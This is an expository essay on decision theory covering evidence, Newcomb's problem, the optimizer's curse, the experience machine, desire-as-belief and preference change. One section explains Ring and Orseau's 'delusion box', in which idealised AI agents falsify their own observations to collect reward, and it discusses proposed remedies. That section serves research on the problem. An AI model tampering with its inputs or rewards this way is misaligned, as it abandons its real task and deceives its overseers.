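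The agent must also be certain that she will update by conditionalization and then choose the best act. If the applicant knows that discouragement would provoke her into applying, the adviser's report is worth nothing to her. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who would do better not to look, because he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.

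The evidence need not make anything certain. A glimpse in poor light may raise someone's confidence that a cloth is green without giving her a fact she could state exactly. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating on such evidence, and Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989), showed that Good's result holds for people who follow it. Skyrms generalised the result further, to any agent who treats the coming change in her beliefs as learning, so that her present probability equals the average of the probabilities she might end up with. The applicant meets this condition, since 0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14 is about 0.4.

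Ahmed and Salow give a stranger counterexample in *Don't Look Now*. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points to one of sixty positions. A person who glances at it can tell the position only to within one. She may bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if she wins. Before she looks, odd and even are equally likely, so she should refuse both bets. If the hand is at 53, a glance tells her only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so she can see in advance that looking will cost her 60 cents.

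This case seems paradoxical because, if she knew that her evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", she could work out that the hand was in the middle. Ahmed and Salow suppose that a glance doesn't tell her exactly what her evidence is. Anyone who thinks that people always know what their evidence is will reject the example. It also fails if she thinks the middle position is much more likely than its neighbours, since she would take the losing bet only if she gave each neighbour a probability above one quarter. But Ahmed and Salow don't need to show that eyesight works like this. Good's proof requires the possible results of an observation to exclude one another, as the adviser's two reports do, and it isn't obvious that everything people learn by looking meets this condition.

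The proof also relies on the independence axiom, which people with Allais's preferences violate by preferring L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. Suppose such a person could find out before choosing whether the winning ticket is one of numbers 35 to 100. If it is, the two lotteries in each pair pay the same and she is indifferent. If it isn't, L1 is the same gamble as L3, and L2 the same as L4, so she cannot strictly prefer both L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. In at least one of the two choices, then, she will be willing to take the lottery she now rejects, whatever she finds out.

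One could conclude that Allais's preferences are irrational, because no sensible person avoids free information. Ahmed and Salow answer that this begs the question. Evidence that falls short of proof can mislead. An expected utility maximiser always finds this risk worth taking, but someone who gives more weight to risk than the axioms allow may not.

They offer a weaker principle that holds in both cases: a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can freely do so. The applicant could give her application to the adviser and ask him to post it only if his opinion is favourable. She then has four plans. Posting it whatever he thinks is worth 2, never posting it is worth 0, posting it only if he is favourable is worth 5.2, and posting it only if he is unfavourable is worth −3.2. The extra plans cannot make her worse off, because she still has both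 of her original options, and she never has to hear his opinion. In the clock case, a machine that could read the hand exactly would win the agent 40 cents every time. Looking helps when it lets the agent carry out such a plan, which looking at the clock does not.

### Acts that bring good news

A favourable report is good news for the applicant although it does nothing to get her in. What she does herself can also be news of this kind. In Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the value of an act is its desirability, a measure of how welcome the news would be that she performs it. The formula is

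V(A) = Σ P(B | A) × V(A and B),

where the propositions B cover all the possibilities and exactly one of them is true. Savage's formula uses the plain probability of each state. Jeffrey's uses its probability given the act, so it works even when B depends on what she does. The applicant can take B to be "the university gives me a place", which she had to avoid in her table. The probability is 0.4 if she applies and 0 if she doesn't, and the two acts again come to 2 and 0.

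Jeffrey wanted a theory of decision that made no use of causes. An act therefore gets credit for whatever it makes more probable, even if it only indicates it. Newcomb's problem separates the two. A person has taken a psychological test that predicts fairly well how people will choose in the following situation. She may take an opaque box, or she may take both the opaque box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The experimenter has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the test predicted that she would take only that, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Suppose that the prediction has a 0.6 probability of being right whichever she does, and that a dollar is a unit of utility. Then

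V(one box) = 0.6 × 1,000,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 600,000

V(both boxes) = 0.4 × 1,001,000 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 401,000.

By Jeffrey's formula, she should take one box as long as the prediction is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Philosophers call the theory that ranks acts this way evidential decision theory.

However, her choice cannot affect what is in the box. If m is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000m and taking both is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000, so she gains $1,000 by taking both, whatever m is. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, which has several versions. In Skyrms's version, the states are the causal conditions already in place when the agent chooses, and each state's probability is not conditional on what she does.

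The two theories disagree only when an act is evidence of success without causing it. If the experimenter decided whether to put the million in the box after watching her choose, and got it right 60 per cent of the time, taking one box would make the million more likely to be there. Both theories would then value taking one box at 600,000 and taking both at 401,000, so both would recommend taking one.

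The applicant's table followed a rule that states must be independent of acts. That rule doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because "independent" can mean statistically or causally independent. Schwarz points out that someone could use "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as the states. These are statistically independent of the acts, since their probabilities are the same for both, and taking one box then has the higher expected utility. "The million is there" and "the million is not there" are causally independent of the acts, and with those states taking both boxes has the higher expected utility. The university's disposition is both statistically and causally independent of applying, so the applicant doesn't have to choose between the two readings.

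Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory. Skyrms supposes that the experimenter offers a free look inside the opaque box, and that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Someone who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, because she then knows what the opaque box contains. Looking is therefore bad news, with an expected value of $401,000 compared with $600,000 for taking one box without looking. An evidential decision theorist should pay up to $199,000 to avoid looking.

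Causal decision theorists would look at the evidence, but their theory may also recommend refusing free evidence in some cases. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a person would take if she had no reason to favour either, and has put a dollar in that one. Unknown to the psychologist, a bystander has seen where the dollar is and offers the person a note naming the box. The note has a 90 per cent chance of being right. She gets the dollar if she ignores the note, but if she reads it, she will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. Skyrms had defended Good's theorem for causal decision theory, and Schwarz takes cases like this to show that the defence fails. If he is right, refusing free evidence is not a problem only for evidential theorists.

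### Judging a rule by its results

Evidential theorists argue for taking one box by asking their opponents, "why ain'cha rich?" In a hypothetical case, a thousand people take one box and a thousand take both, and 60 per cent of the predictions are right in each group.

| | Million in the box | No million in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 600 people get $1,000,000 | 400 people get $0 |
| Take both boxes | 400 people get $1,001,000 | 600 people get $1,000 |

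In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is right 60% of the time, people who take one box get $600,000 on average, and people who take both get $401,000. The argument is that everyone wants money, and a decision rule that reliably leaves its followers with less of what they want must be a bad rule.

The causal theorist replies by comparing people within each column of the table. Whether the box was full or empty, people who took both boxes are $1,000 richer than those who took one. One-boxers are richer on average because more of them had a full box, which the experimenter had filled before they chose. Nobody in the table would have got more by leaving the $1,000. If an eccentric gave a million dollars to everyone she expected to get a sum wrong, people who got it wrong would tend to be rich, but the correct answer would be the same.

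Causal theorists can admit that being the kind of person who takes one box is an advantage. If someone faced the test tomorrow and could become such a person tonight, causal theorists would advise her to do so, because the change would affect the prediction. Once the box has been filled or left empty, it is too late to influence its contents. Evidential theorists find this unsatisfying because a causal theorist facing the boxes takes both, even though she can foresee that people who do so usually leave with $1,000.

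In ordinary cases, results are a fair test of a rule. If a hundred people apply with a 0.4 chance of a place and a hundred like them stay at home, both groups face the same mix of universities, and the difference in their average scores is due to what they did. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow different rules face boxes with different contents. The two sides already disagreed about whether that makes the comparison unfair or is what a sensible chooser should take into account, so the argument from results cannot settle the question.

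### Expecting too much of the best option

So far the applicant has known her expected utilities exactly. A real applicant has only rough estimates, and if she chooses the option with the highest estimate, she should expect it to turn out worse than she estimated.

Suppose she is comparing three courses that all have a true expected utility of 0, in the sense that 0 is the figure she would reach if she had unlimited time and resources to work it out. Her estimate for each course has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate taken alone is right on average. But she will choose the course with the highest, and the highest of three such estimates averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. It grows with the number of options. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two and 1.74 with fifteen, according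 to Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*

Because the three courses are equally good, she loses nothing by her choice. Only her forecast of her score is wrong. If the true values differ, she may also pick the wrong course. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give these figures for three options as the true values move apart:

| Separation of true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
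|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Because of a simulation error, the original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 for a separation of 1. The corrected figures show that an agent with a good chance of choosing the best option can still make a forecast that is far off. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, distinguishes finding the best treatment from estimating how good it is, and concludes that the best correction depends on which the decision-maker wants.

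Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to measure how much selection contributes to disappointing project results, which people usually blame on optimism or deliberate exaggeration. They studied 5,610 Californian highway projects, for which the state normally hired the lowest bidder. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion, and the final costs were $2.77 billion higher. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attributed about 24 per cent of the overrun to bids that were too low across the board and 67 per cent to choosing the lowest bid. The split is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 45 per cent for the general bias. They had to estimate that bias from the 131 projects with a single bidder, where no selection could have taken place.

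Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as the applicant treated the adviser's report, as evidence to combine with what she believed already. Suppose she thinks that the true values of courses are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and that her estimate v of a course has an unbiased normal error with variance τ². Her corrected estimate is then

(τ² × μ + σ² × v) / (σ² + τ²),

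which lies between μ and v, and is closer to μ the less reliable the estimate is.

This correction can change her decision. Suppose courses average 2, with a standard deviation of 2. She estimates a distant course at 8, with a standard error of 4, and a nearby one at 6, with a standard error of 2. The corrected figures are 3.2 for the distant course and 4 for the nearby one, so she should choose the nearby one. If both estimates were equally reliable, the correction would lower her expectations but not change the ranking.

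The raw estimates were right on average for any given true value, but she knows only the estimates when she chooses. The corrected figure is right on average given those estimates. Since her choice depends only on them, choosing the option with the highest corrected figure adds no bias. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove that this holds for distributions of any shape.

A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the remedy, objected that the corrected figures are also estimates, so the problem might recur. It doesn't if the agent is right about how true values vary and how large her errors are, but she usually has to guess both. Suppose the three courses are all worth 0, but she believes that true values vary with a standard deviation of 1. She will halve each estimate, and the highest corrected estimate will still be 0.42 too high on average.

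She could try to use the estimates themselves to learn how much the true values vary. If the estimates are no more spread out than her errors would make them, the courses are probably about equally good. Statisticians call this hierarchical modelling, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used it. It works poorly with only three courses. Records of past decisions can help, but they usually contain results only for the options that people chose. In a simulation by Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, general overestimation caused 44 per cent of the disappointment, but a standard regression on the chosen options gave a figure of 100 per cent.

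Moving every estimate towards the average can also be wrong. *Updating Toward the Signal* points out that the corrected figure need not lie between the prior mean and the estimate unless the distributions have a suitable shape, as normal ones do. Suppose a course is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and the estimate is always exactly 4 too high or 4 too low. The average course is worth 5, but an estimate of 6 means that this one is worth 10. Bayes' rule correctly gives 10, while the formula for normal distributions gives a figure between 5 and 6.

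The hardest errors to correct are in the model that produces the estimates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that predicts past outcomes accurately, uses data from randomly assigned treatments, and passes a check on held-back data. The treatment it ranks highest achieves nothing, although its forecast is at least half of the best possible outcome. The model is accurate where data are plentiful and badly wrong where they are scarce, and searching for the highest forecast picks a treatment from where it is wrong. Bayes' rule would not help an agent who was certain that this model was correct, because she would give no probability to any hypothesis that allowed for the mistake.

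## When utility depends on what the agent believes

Every calculation so far has kept the applicant's utilities separate from her probabilities. The game theorist Ken Binmore, in *Rational Decisions* (2009), treats this separation as a condition of rational choice. Under his Aesop principle, an agent's preferences, her beliefs and her view of what she can do should all be independent of one another. The name comes from Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox breaks the principle because he judges the grapes' taste by their height, which is no evidence of it. He would still have broken it if he had admitted that they were sweet but stopped wanting them because he could not reach them.

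The principle stops a desire from counting twice. Suppose the admissions figures support a 0.2 probability of admission, but the applicant wants the place so badly that she comes to believe the probability is 0.4. At 0.2, applying is worth 30 × 0.2 − 10 = −4. At 0.4 it is worth 2, so she applies. Her desire for the place counts once through the utility of 20, where it belongs, and again through the probability.

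When beliefs affect preferences, utilities become hard to measure. The standard gamble measured the value of staying at home by varying the chance of a place until she was indifferent. If a place appealed to her less as it became less likely, the value of the prize would change along with the chance, and her point of indifference would not measure the value of staying at home against a fixed standard.

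Economists usually assume that the separation holds. *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* describes their model as one in which constraints and beliefs determine which actions the agent thinks she can take, and she picks the one she already ranks highest. Her choices cannot confirm the assumption, because they depend only on her probabilities multiplied by her utilities. Suppose a second applicant thinks acceptance and rejection equally likely, but every outcome matters 0.8 times as much to her if the university is disposed to accept her and 1.2 times as much if it is not. For her, applying is worth 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × (−12) = 2, as it is for the first applicant, and the two would also agree about every other act and bet. Savage rules out the second description only by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Mongin (2011) discusses a similar thesis, which he credits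 to Donald Davidson, that decision theory improves on everyday explanations by belief and desire but also fails to separate the two empirically.

### Being satisfied and feeling satisfied

The applicant can have a score of 20 before she hears that she has a place. If a clerk sent her an acceptance letter by mistake, she would be delighted even though her score was −10.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that makes this kind of error permanent. Neuropsychologists could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. She could choose her experiences in advance, two years at a time, and once inside she would not know she was there. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in. He suggested that we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them,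 that we want to be a certain sort of person, and that a man-made reality would cut us off from anything deeper.

Nozick was arguing against the view that only how a life feels from the inside matters, which utilitarians held when they took utility to be pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they looked for other foundations as people questioned that idea of utility, and some settled on the satisfaction of preferences. The machine poses no special problem for a theory based on preference. When the applicant decides, she knows that a simulated degree would leave her without a place, so she does not count a place among the machine's benefits. If she cared only about experiences, the simulated degree would be as good to her as a real one, and by the same theory she should plug in.

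It is less clear that refusing the machine shows a concern for reality, since people might distrust the technology or be attached to the lives they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second explanation in a 2010 paper, *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* He asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation, and that they could stay in it or return to reality. When he gave no details of the real life, 46 per cent chose to stay. The figure was 87 per cent when the real life was that of a prisoner, and 50 per cent when it was that of a rich artist in Monaco.

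If people cared only about living in reality, hardly anyone would have stayed in the simulation. But about half chose to leave a familiar life for a reality they knew nothing about, and attachment to the familiar cannot explain that choice. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better, so the result doesn't establish that they valued reality for itself.

Hedonists can instead accept that people want more than experiences. Matthew Silverstein argued in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) that we acquired our desire for real achievements because pursuing them tends to make us happy, and that the desire persists even when satisfying it wouldn't make us happy. If he is right, refusing the machine satisfies a preference without making the person better off. This is an objection to measuring welfare by preference satisfaction, but a preference about the world can still be satisfied or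 frustrated without the person noticing.

### Hope, fear and the wish not to know

People care about how they feel while they wait to learn an outcome. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001), by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, includes states of mind among the outcomes, such as anxiety, which depend on the chances a person currently faces. She still maximises expected utility, but over these enlarged outcomes. A shareholder may worry for years about a crash that never comes, and if owning shares makes her worry, she will want a higher return from them.

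Whether such feelings give the applicant a reason to avoid evidence depends on how they vary with probability. Suppose she has already applied, so she has nothing left to decide, and the adviser from the previous section offers her his report. There is a 0.44 probability that the report will raise her probability of success from 0.4 to about 0.73; otherwise it will lower it to about 0.14. The table shows the average value of her hope with and without the report, for three ways in which that value might depend on her probability of success, p.

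| Value of hope | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| 10p | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10√p | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 10p² | 1.6 | 2.4 |

In the first row, the value of hope is linear in p. Her possible later probabilities average out to her present one, so the report doesn't change the expected value of her hope, and she has no reason to seek or avoid it. In the second row, the value is concave, rising steeply at first and then levelling off. Even a probability of 0.04 gives her a fifth of the comfort of certainty. She expects to lose more from bad news than she gains from good news, so she should turn the report down. In the third row, the value is convex, so hope is worth little until success is likely. She should welcome the report even though she can't act on it.

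This is consistent with Good's theorem, which covers only evidence that leaves the outcomes unchanged. When her feelings are part of the outcome, hearing the report changes the outcome. If she had not yet decided whether to apply, she would have to weigh how much the report would help her decide against the hope she might lose by hearing it.

Caplin and Leahy's agent has accurate beliefs and can protect her hopes only by staying ignorant. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker allow beliefs to be inaccurate. They ask which beliefs would make a person best off on average, counting both the pleasure of looking forward to good things and the harm done by decisions based on false beliefs. Suppose that overestimating her chance of a place by b adds 2b to the applicant's utility while she waits, but also leads her to neglect her other plans, which lowers her utility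 by 10b². When b is small, the loss is smaller than the gain, because a plan close to the best one is nearly as good. Some optimism therefore makes her better off, and the ideal amount in this example is b = 0.1, where she gains 0.2 and loses 0.1.

Brunnermeier and Parker's agent doesn't know that she is optimistic. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility according to her beliefs. But her preferences have helped shape those beliefs, which the Aesop principle forbids.

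The economist Emily Oster and the neurologists Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey looked for this behaviour among people at risk of Huntington's disease, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013). The disease is hereditary and fatal, and symptoms usually begin in middle age. The child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting the mutation. A genetic test can show years in advance whether someone has it, which ought to help people decide when to retire or whether to have children. Yet fewer than one in ten people at risk in the United States take the test before they have symptoms.

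Oster and colleagues used an observational study of 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the test when they joined. About every nine months, participants had a neurological examination and answered questions about their lives and how they saw their own risk. The researchers could use the examinations to follow each person's risk as early signs appeared, and compare it with what the person believed and did, and with the behaviour of people who knew they carried the mutation.

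Untested people were too optimistic about their health. They also made decisions, for instance about retirement, much as people without the mutation did, while those who knew they had it behaved quite differently. Testing became more common as the risk rose. This is hard to explain if people test only for information, because somebody with clear signs of the disease has little left to learn. Brunnermeier and Parker's model can explain it. An untested person can go on believing that she is healthy, and a test would end that. The more likely she is to be ill, the more she loses by planning as if she were well, until the test becomes worth taking.

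The participants had all put off testing before they joined, so they may have been more inclined than others to avoid the result. Some people may also avoid the test because they fear losing insurance. That fear could explain low rates of testing, but not why untested people would underestimate their risk.

### Scoring observations instead of the world

A person deciding whether to enter Nozick's machine has preferences about the world, but a utility function need not refer to the world. For example, if the applicant's utility depended only on whether she held an acceptance letter, forging one would give her the full 20.

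Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined this possibility for artificial agents in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agents are mathematical idealisations based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. These agents assign utility to their histories of actions and observations. Ring and Orseau added a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's inputs. The agent can program the box to replace its real observations with any others it chooses.

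A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward as part of each observation and maximises the total. If it can earn an average of 0.7 per step by acting on the world, but can program the box to make every observation show a reward of 1, then programming the box is the better plan. The agent is not mistaken about anything and may correctly predict that the world outside will stay as it is, but its utility function doesn't take that into account.

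Ring and Orseau found the same problem in two other agents. One seeks a certain pattern of observations, which the box can supply. The other tries to predict its observations, which is easy when the box makes them all alike. The exception was a knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility comes from ruling out hypotheses about its environment. Observations it has written for itself rule out nothing, so it leaves the box alone. But few people would want an agent that cares only about knowledge, and the result doesn't show how to build one that reliably does anything else.

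Bill Hibbard proposed a more general answer in *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012). His agent first infers a model of the environment from its history, and then computes utility from the state of the environment in that model. If h is the history and z a possible course of the environment's internal states, then

U(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z),

where the sum runs over every z that the model allows. If the agent already knows how the box works, it can predict that using the box would change its observations and leave the rest of z as it was. A plan to use it therefore earns nothing. For the applicant, this amounts to valuing the place and treating the letter as evidence of it.

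The agent still has to estimate z from what it observes, so it matters which beliefs it uses to judge a plan. If it uses what its present model predicts, the box is worthless. If it uses what it would believe afterwards, it wants to believe that it has a place rather than to have one, and the box becomes attractive again if false observations would corrupt its model.

Hibbard also acknowledged that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designer can therefore give only a description, such as "a person with a place at a university", which the agent must match to something in the model it learns. The description makes assumptions about the environment, so the method cannot work in every possible environment, though Hibbard expected it to work for agents designed to act in the physical world. He did not show how to write descriptions that pick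 out the right thing. Peter de Blanc raised a related difficulty in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent may replace its model with a better one in which nothing corresponds exactly to the objects it was built to value, and it then needs a way to carry its utilities over to the new model.

### Whether evidence can show what is worth wanting

The applicant's visit to the gloomy university changed only what she expected life there to be like. But suppose she then talks to a retired scholar and concludes that a life of study isn't worth wanting, even though she would enjoy it as much as she had expected. She seems to have learned something about value itself.

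Hume held that no belief could produce such a change without the help of another desire. One way to oppose him is to say that desiring something just is believing that it would be good, or at least that the two always go together. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a sequel in 1996, the philosopher David Lewis argued that this is incompatible with decision theory. He used Jeffrey's measure of desirability, V, and in the simplest version of the argument every complete possible course of events is either good, with a value of 1, or not good, with a value of 0. For a proposition A, let Å be the proposition that A would be good. The thesis is that

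V(A) = P(Å)

for any reasonable agent, and that it remains true as she learns more.

Let A be "she goes to university", so that Å is "going would be good". Suppose she gives each a probability of one half and treats them as independent. Suppose also that the thesis holds for her at the start, so V(A) is one half too. She then learns from a reliable source that at least one of the two is true. The table gives her probabilities before and after she learns this.

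| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She goes, and going would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She goes, and going would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She does not go, and going would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She does not go, and going would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her probability that going would be good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. The desirability of going is still 1/2, because V(A) depends only on probabilities given that she goes. The evidence ruled out no case in which she goes, and the first two rows remain equally likely. So the thesis, which held before she learned this, now fails. The same thing happens whenever she gives some probability both to Å and to the case in the bottom row. This is a shortened version of Lewis's argument. He noted that learning A should leave V(A) unchanged, which implies that A and Å must always be independent, and then showed that further evidence can make them dependent.

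The argument assumes that evidence never changes the value of a complete course of events. This holds if the description of a course of events already includes whether it is good, because there is then nothing more to learn about its value, and evidence can only bear on which course of events is actual. So the assumption need not beg the question against someone who thinks we can learn what is valuable.

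Huw Price suggested in 1989 that desire should match a conditional belief instead, so that V(A) = P(Å | A). In the example, both sides are 1/2 before and after, so the contradiction disappears. But a Humean can accept this equation too. If G is the proposition that the actual course of events is a good one, then in Lewis's simple case V(A) equals P(G | A), whatever A is. The Humean can say that the agent has one basic desire, for G, and ordinary beliefs about what would bring G about.

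Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek pointed out in 1997 that the proof depends on evidential decision theory, whereas Lewis preferred causal decision theory. Suppose the applicant's choice cannot affect whether going would be good. Causal decision theory then values going at P(Å) × 1 + P(not Å) × 0, which is P(Å). That value rises to 2/3 when her belief does, as the thesis requires. This reply works for acts, but the original thesis covered everything a person might desire, including things she cannot affect. In a later paper, Hájek and Philip Pettit proposed that "good" works like "here" or "now", so that the proposition Å stands for depends on the agent's state of mind. Lewis's proof would then fail, because it requires Å to stand for the same proposition before and after she learns something.

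In *Desire-as-Belief Revisited* (2009), Richard Bradley and Christian List distinguish factual propositions, such as "she goes to university", from evaluative ones, such as "going would be good". They argue that the contradiction does not follow if the thesis, and the requirement that learning A leave the desire for A unchanged, apply only to factual propositions. In the example, the applicant learned that "she will go or going would be good". This mixes fact and value, so a defender of the thesis can deny that desirability should respond to it as Lewis assumed.

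Their solution still requires that learning a fact should not by itself change her confidence that the fact is good. This is plausible if she learns only that the university has room for her, but less so if she learns that she will decide to go after a year of careful thought, since that decision is some evidence that going is worthwhile. A defender could answer that the evidence comes from her careful judgement and not from her going, but would then need a rule for how she should learn about value from judgements, including her own.

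## Explaining and modelling changes in preference

The applicant now wants a place less than she did, whether or not the retired scholar taught her something about value. Most changes of preference are easier to explain than hers. Suppose a friend holds a lottery ticket in each hand and lets her take one. At first she doesn't mind which she gets. Then she hears that the left-hand ticket has won, and she wants that one. If the prize has a utility of 100 and each ticket had one chance in a thousand of winning it, each was worth 0.1 to her before the news, whereas now the left-hand ticket is worth 100 and the other is worth 0.

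She has always preferred winning tickets to losing ones. Her preference for the left-hand ticket is derived, meaning that she holds it because of another preference and a belief. Only the belief has changed. A fundamental preference rests on no other preference. In Savage's framework, preferences among fully described outcomes are fundamental and preferences among acts are derived. An unfavourable report from the adviser makes the applicant prefer staying at home, but it leaves her three utilities unchanged. If the utility of a place fell from 20 to 5 while she still expected university life to be the same, her fundamental preferences would have changed. At a probability of 0.4, the expected utility of applying would then be 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −4.

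News can also cause a fundamental change. A climber who has always known the risks may lose her love of climbing after she sees a stranger fall. Seeing the fall changes what she likes, even though she learns nothing new about climbing from it and so gains no reason, given her other preferences, to stop.

People seem to have some fundamental preferences, which don't rest on other preferences. A preference for being rich may not be one of them, because it seems to depend on beliefs about what riches bring. Wealth is unattractive to someone whose neighbours would kill him out of envy. Such examples might make one doubt that any preference is fundamental, but if every preference rested on another, a person's reasons would have to go on for ever or run in a circle. If we keep asking people why they prefer one smell or taste to another, they soon run out of reasons and just like one better. They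 might not like it better in other circumstances, but that doesn't show that the preference rests on a different one now.

### Fixed tastes and changing costs

Many economists prefer to assume that fundamental preferences don't change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone. They complained that an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in tastes has nothing more to say about it, whereas one who takes tastes as fixed must look for a change in prices or incomes. They admitted that nobody could prove the proposal directly and that it had to be judged by the explanations it produced.

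The proposal relies on a distinction between goods and what people get out of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks, whose preference will depend on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Stigler and Becker call the things people ultimately want commodities. A household produces them from goods, time and skill:

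U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills).

The function U never changes, but the time and other resources needed to produce a commodity can. Someone who listens to a lot of good music learns how to listen, so an hour of it gives her more appreciation than before. Because the same amount of appreciation now takes her less time, she consumes more of it, and an observer would say that she had acquired a taste for music.

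With heroin, the commodity is euphoria, and its cost goes up because using heroin reduces a person's capacity to get euphoria from it later. Suppose a dose at first produces 10 units of euphoria, and after a year of use only 5. If the user cuts back from 10 units to 8, he needs 1.6 doses instead of one. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, although he wants euphoria as much as before. If he responded more strongly to the higher cost and cut back to 4 units, he would take only 0.8 of a dose. Stigler and Becker concluded that heroin is addictive because demand for euphoria responds so little to its cost, and that most people reverse cause and effect when they say that addiction makes demand unresponsive. If they are right, a tax on a harmful addictive good mostly takes money from addicts without much reducing their use. They also concluded that a user who had foreseen the consequences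 is better off than if somebody had stopped him.

Fashion seems a harder case, since people learn nothing about a bustle or a padded shoulder that would explain why they stop wearing it. Stigler and Becker attribute changes in fashion to a constant desire for social distinction. Clothes provide distinction only while they are new in the right way, and a garment that everyone owns no longer does, so people keep changing what they wear. Jewellery, large cars and elaborate parties can also provide it. In their account, advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them, and so the apparent cost of prestige, but it does not create the desire for prestige.

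### Rational addiction

In 1988 Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the account of heroin use into a general theory of rational addiction. In their model, a person's utility at any time depends on how much she consumes now and on a stock built up by past consumption, which shrinks if she stops. If the drug is harmful, a larger stock makes her worse off but makes the next dose worth more to her. She knows this and plans her consumption accordingly.

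The following utilities, for a student who is thinking of smoking for this year and next, have these features.

| | Did not smoke the year before | Smoked the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 3 | 1 |
| Does not smoke | 0 | −5 |

If she smoked the year before, smoking gives her 1 and not smoking gives her −5. She is worse off either way, but she now gains 6 by smoking instead of 3. If she smokes in both years, her total is 3 + 1 = 4. If she smokes only next year, it is 0 + 3 = 3, so she starts now. Now suppose the government announces a tax from next year that would cost a smoker 5. If she starts now, she will still smoke next year, because 1 − 5 = −4 is better than −5, and her total will be 3 − 4 = −1. If she never starts, it is 0. The tax therefore stops her from smoking this year, even though it doesn't take effect until next year. A person who thought only about the present year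 would start anyway.

Economists looked for this kind of foresight in records of what people bought. They usually estimated an equation in which consumption this year depends on the price and on consumption last year and next year. Past consumption should matter because it creates a craving, and future consumption should matter because smoking now is worth more to the student if she will also smoke next year. The results fit this prediction for cigarettes, alcohol, cocaine, gambling and the cinema.

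Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the same test to milk, eggs and oranges, and these appeared to be rationally addictive too. A country's consumption of milk changes slowly, so this year's figure resembles both last year's and next year's whether or not anybody is planning ahead. In simulations, Auld and Grootendorst found that the test was likely to give false results whenever consumption was this steady, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. Milk no longer appears addictive under a different equation, which describes a forward-looking addict's consumption over time by the previous period's consumption alone. The fault is therefore in the standard test, not necessarily in the theory. But many of the apparent confirmations of the theory came from that test, so they are much weaker evidence than one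 would expect from their number.

Even a perfect test for foresight would not show whether tastes had changed, because two accounts of the student's behaviour predict the same choices. In the table, the value of smoking for a year rises from 3 to 6 once she has smoked. Becker and Murphy would say that she has one utility function, in which past smoking is an argument. Someone else could say that smoking has changed her preference about smoking and that she foresaw the change.

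### What survives of the strategy

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) doubts that Stigler and Becker's approach has the advantage of being the simplest. He argues that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed may be as arbitrary as the changes of taste they replace, and no better constrained by evidence. In the heroin case, one has to assume a commodity called euphoria, a personal stock of capacity for it, and a demand that responds very little to its cost. Nobody observes any of these directly. But we do know that heroin alters the brain, and if preferences are states of mind, it would be surprising if the drug changed only the cost of satisfying them.

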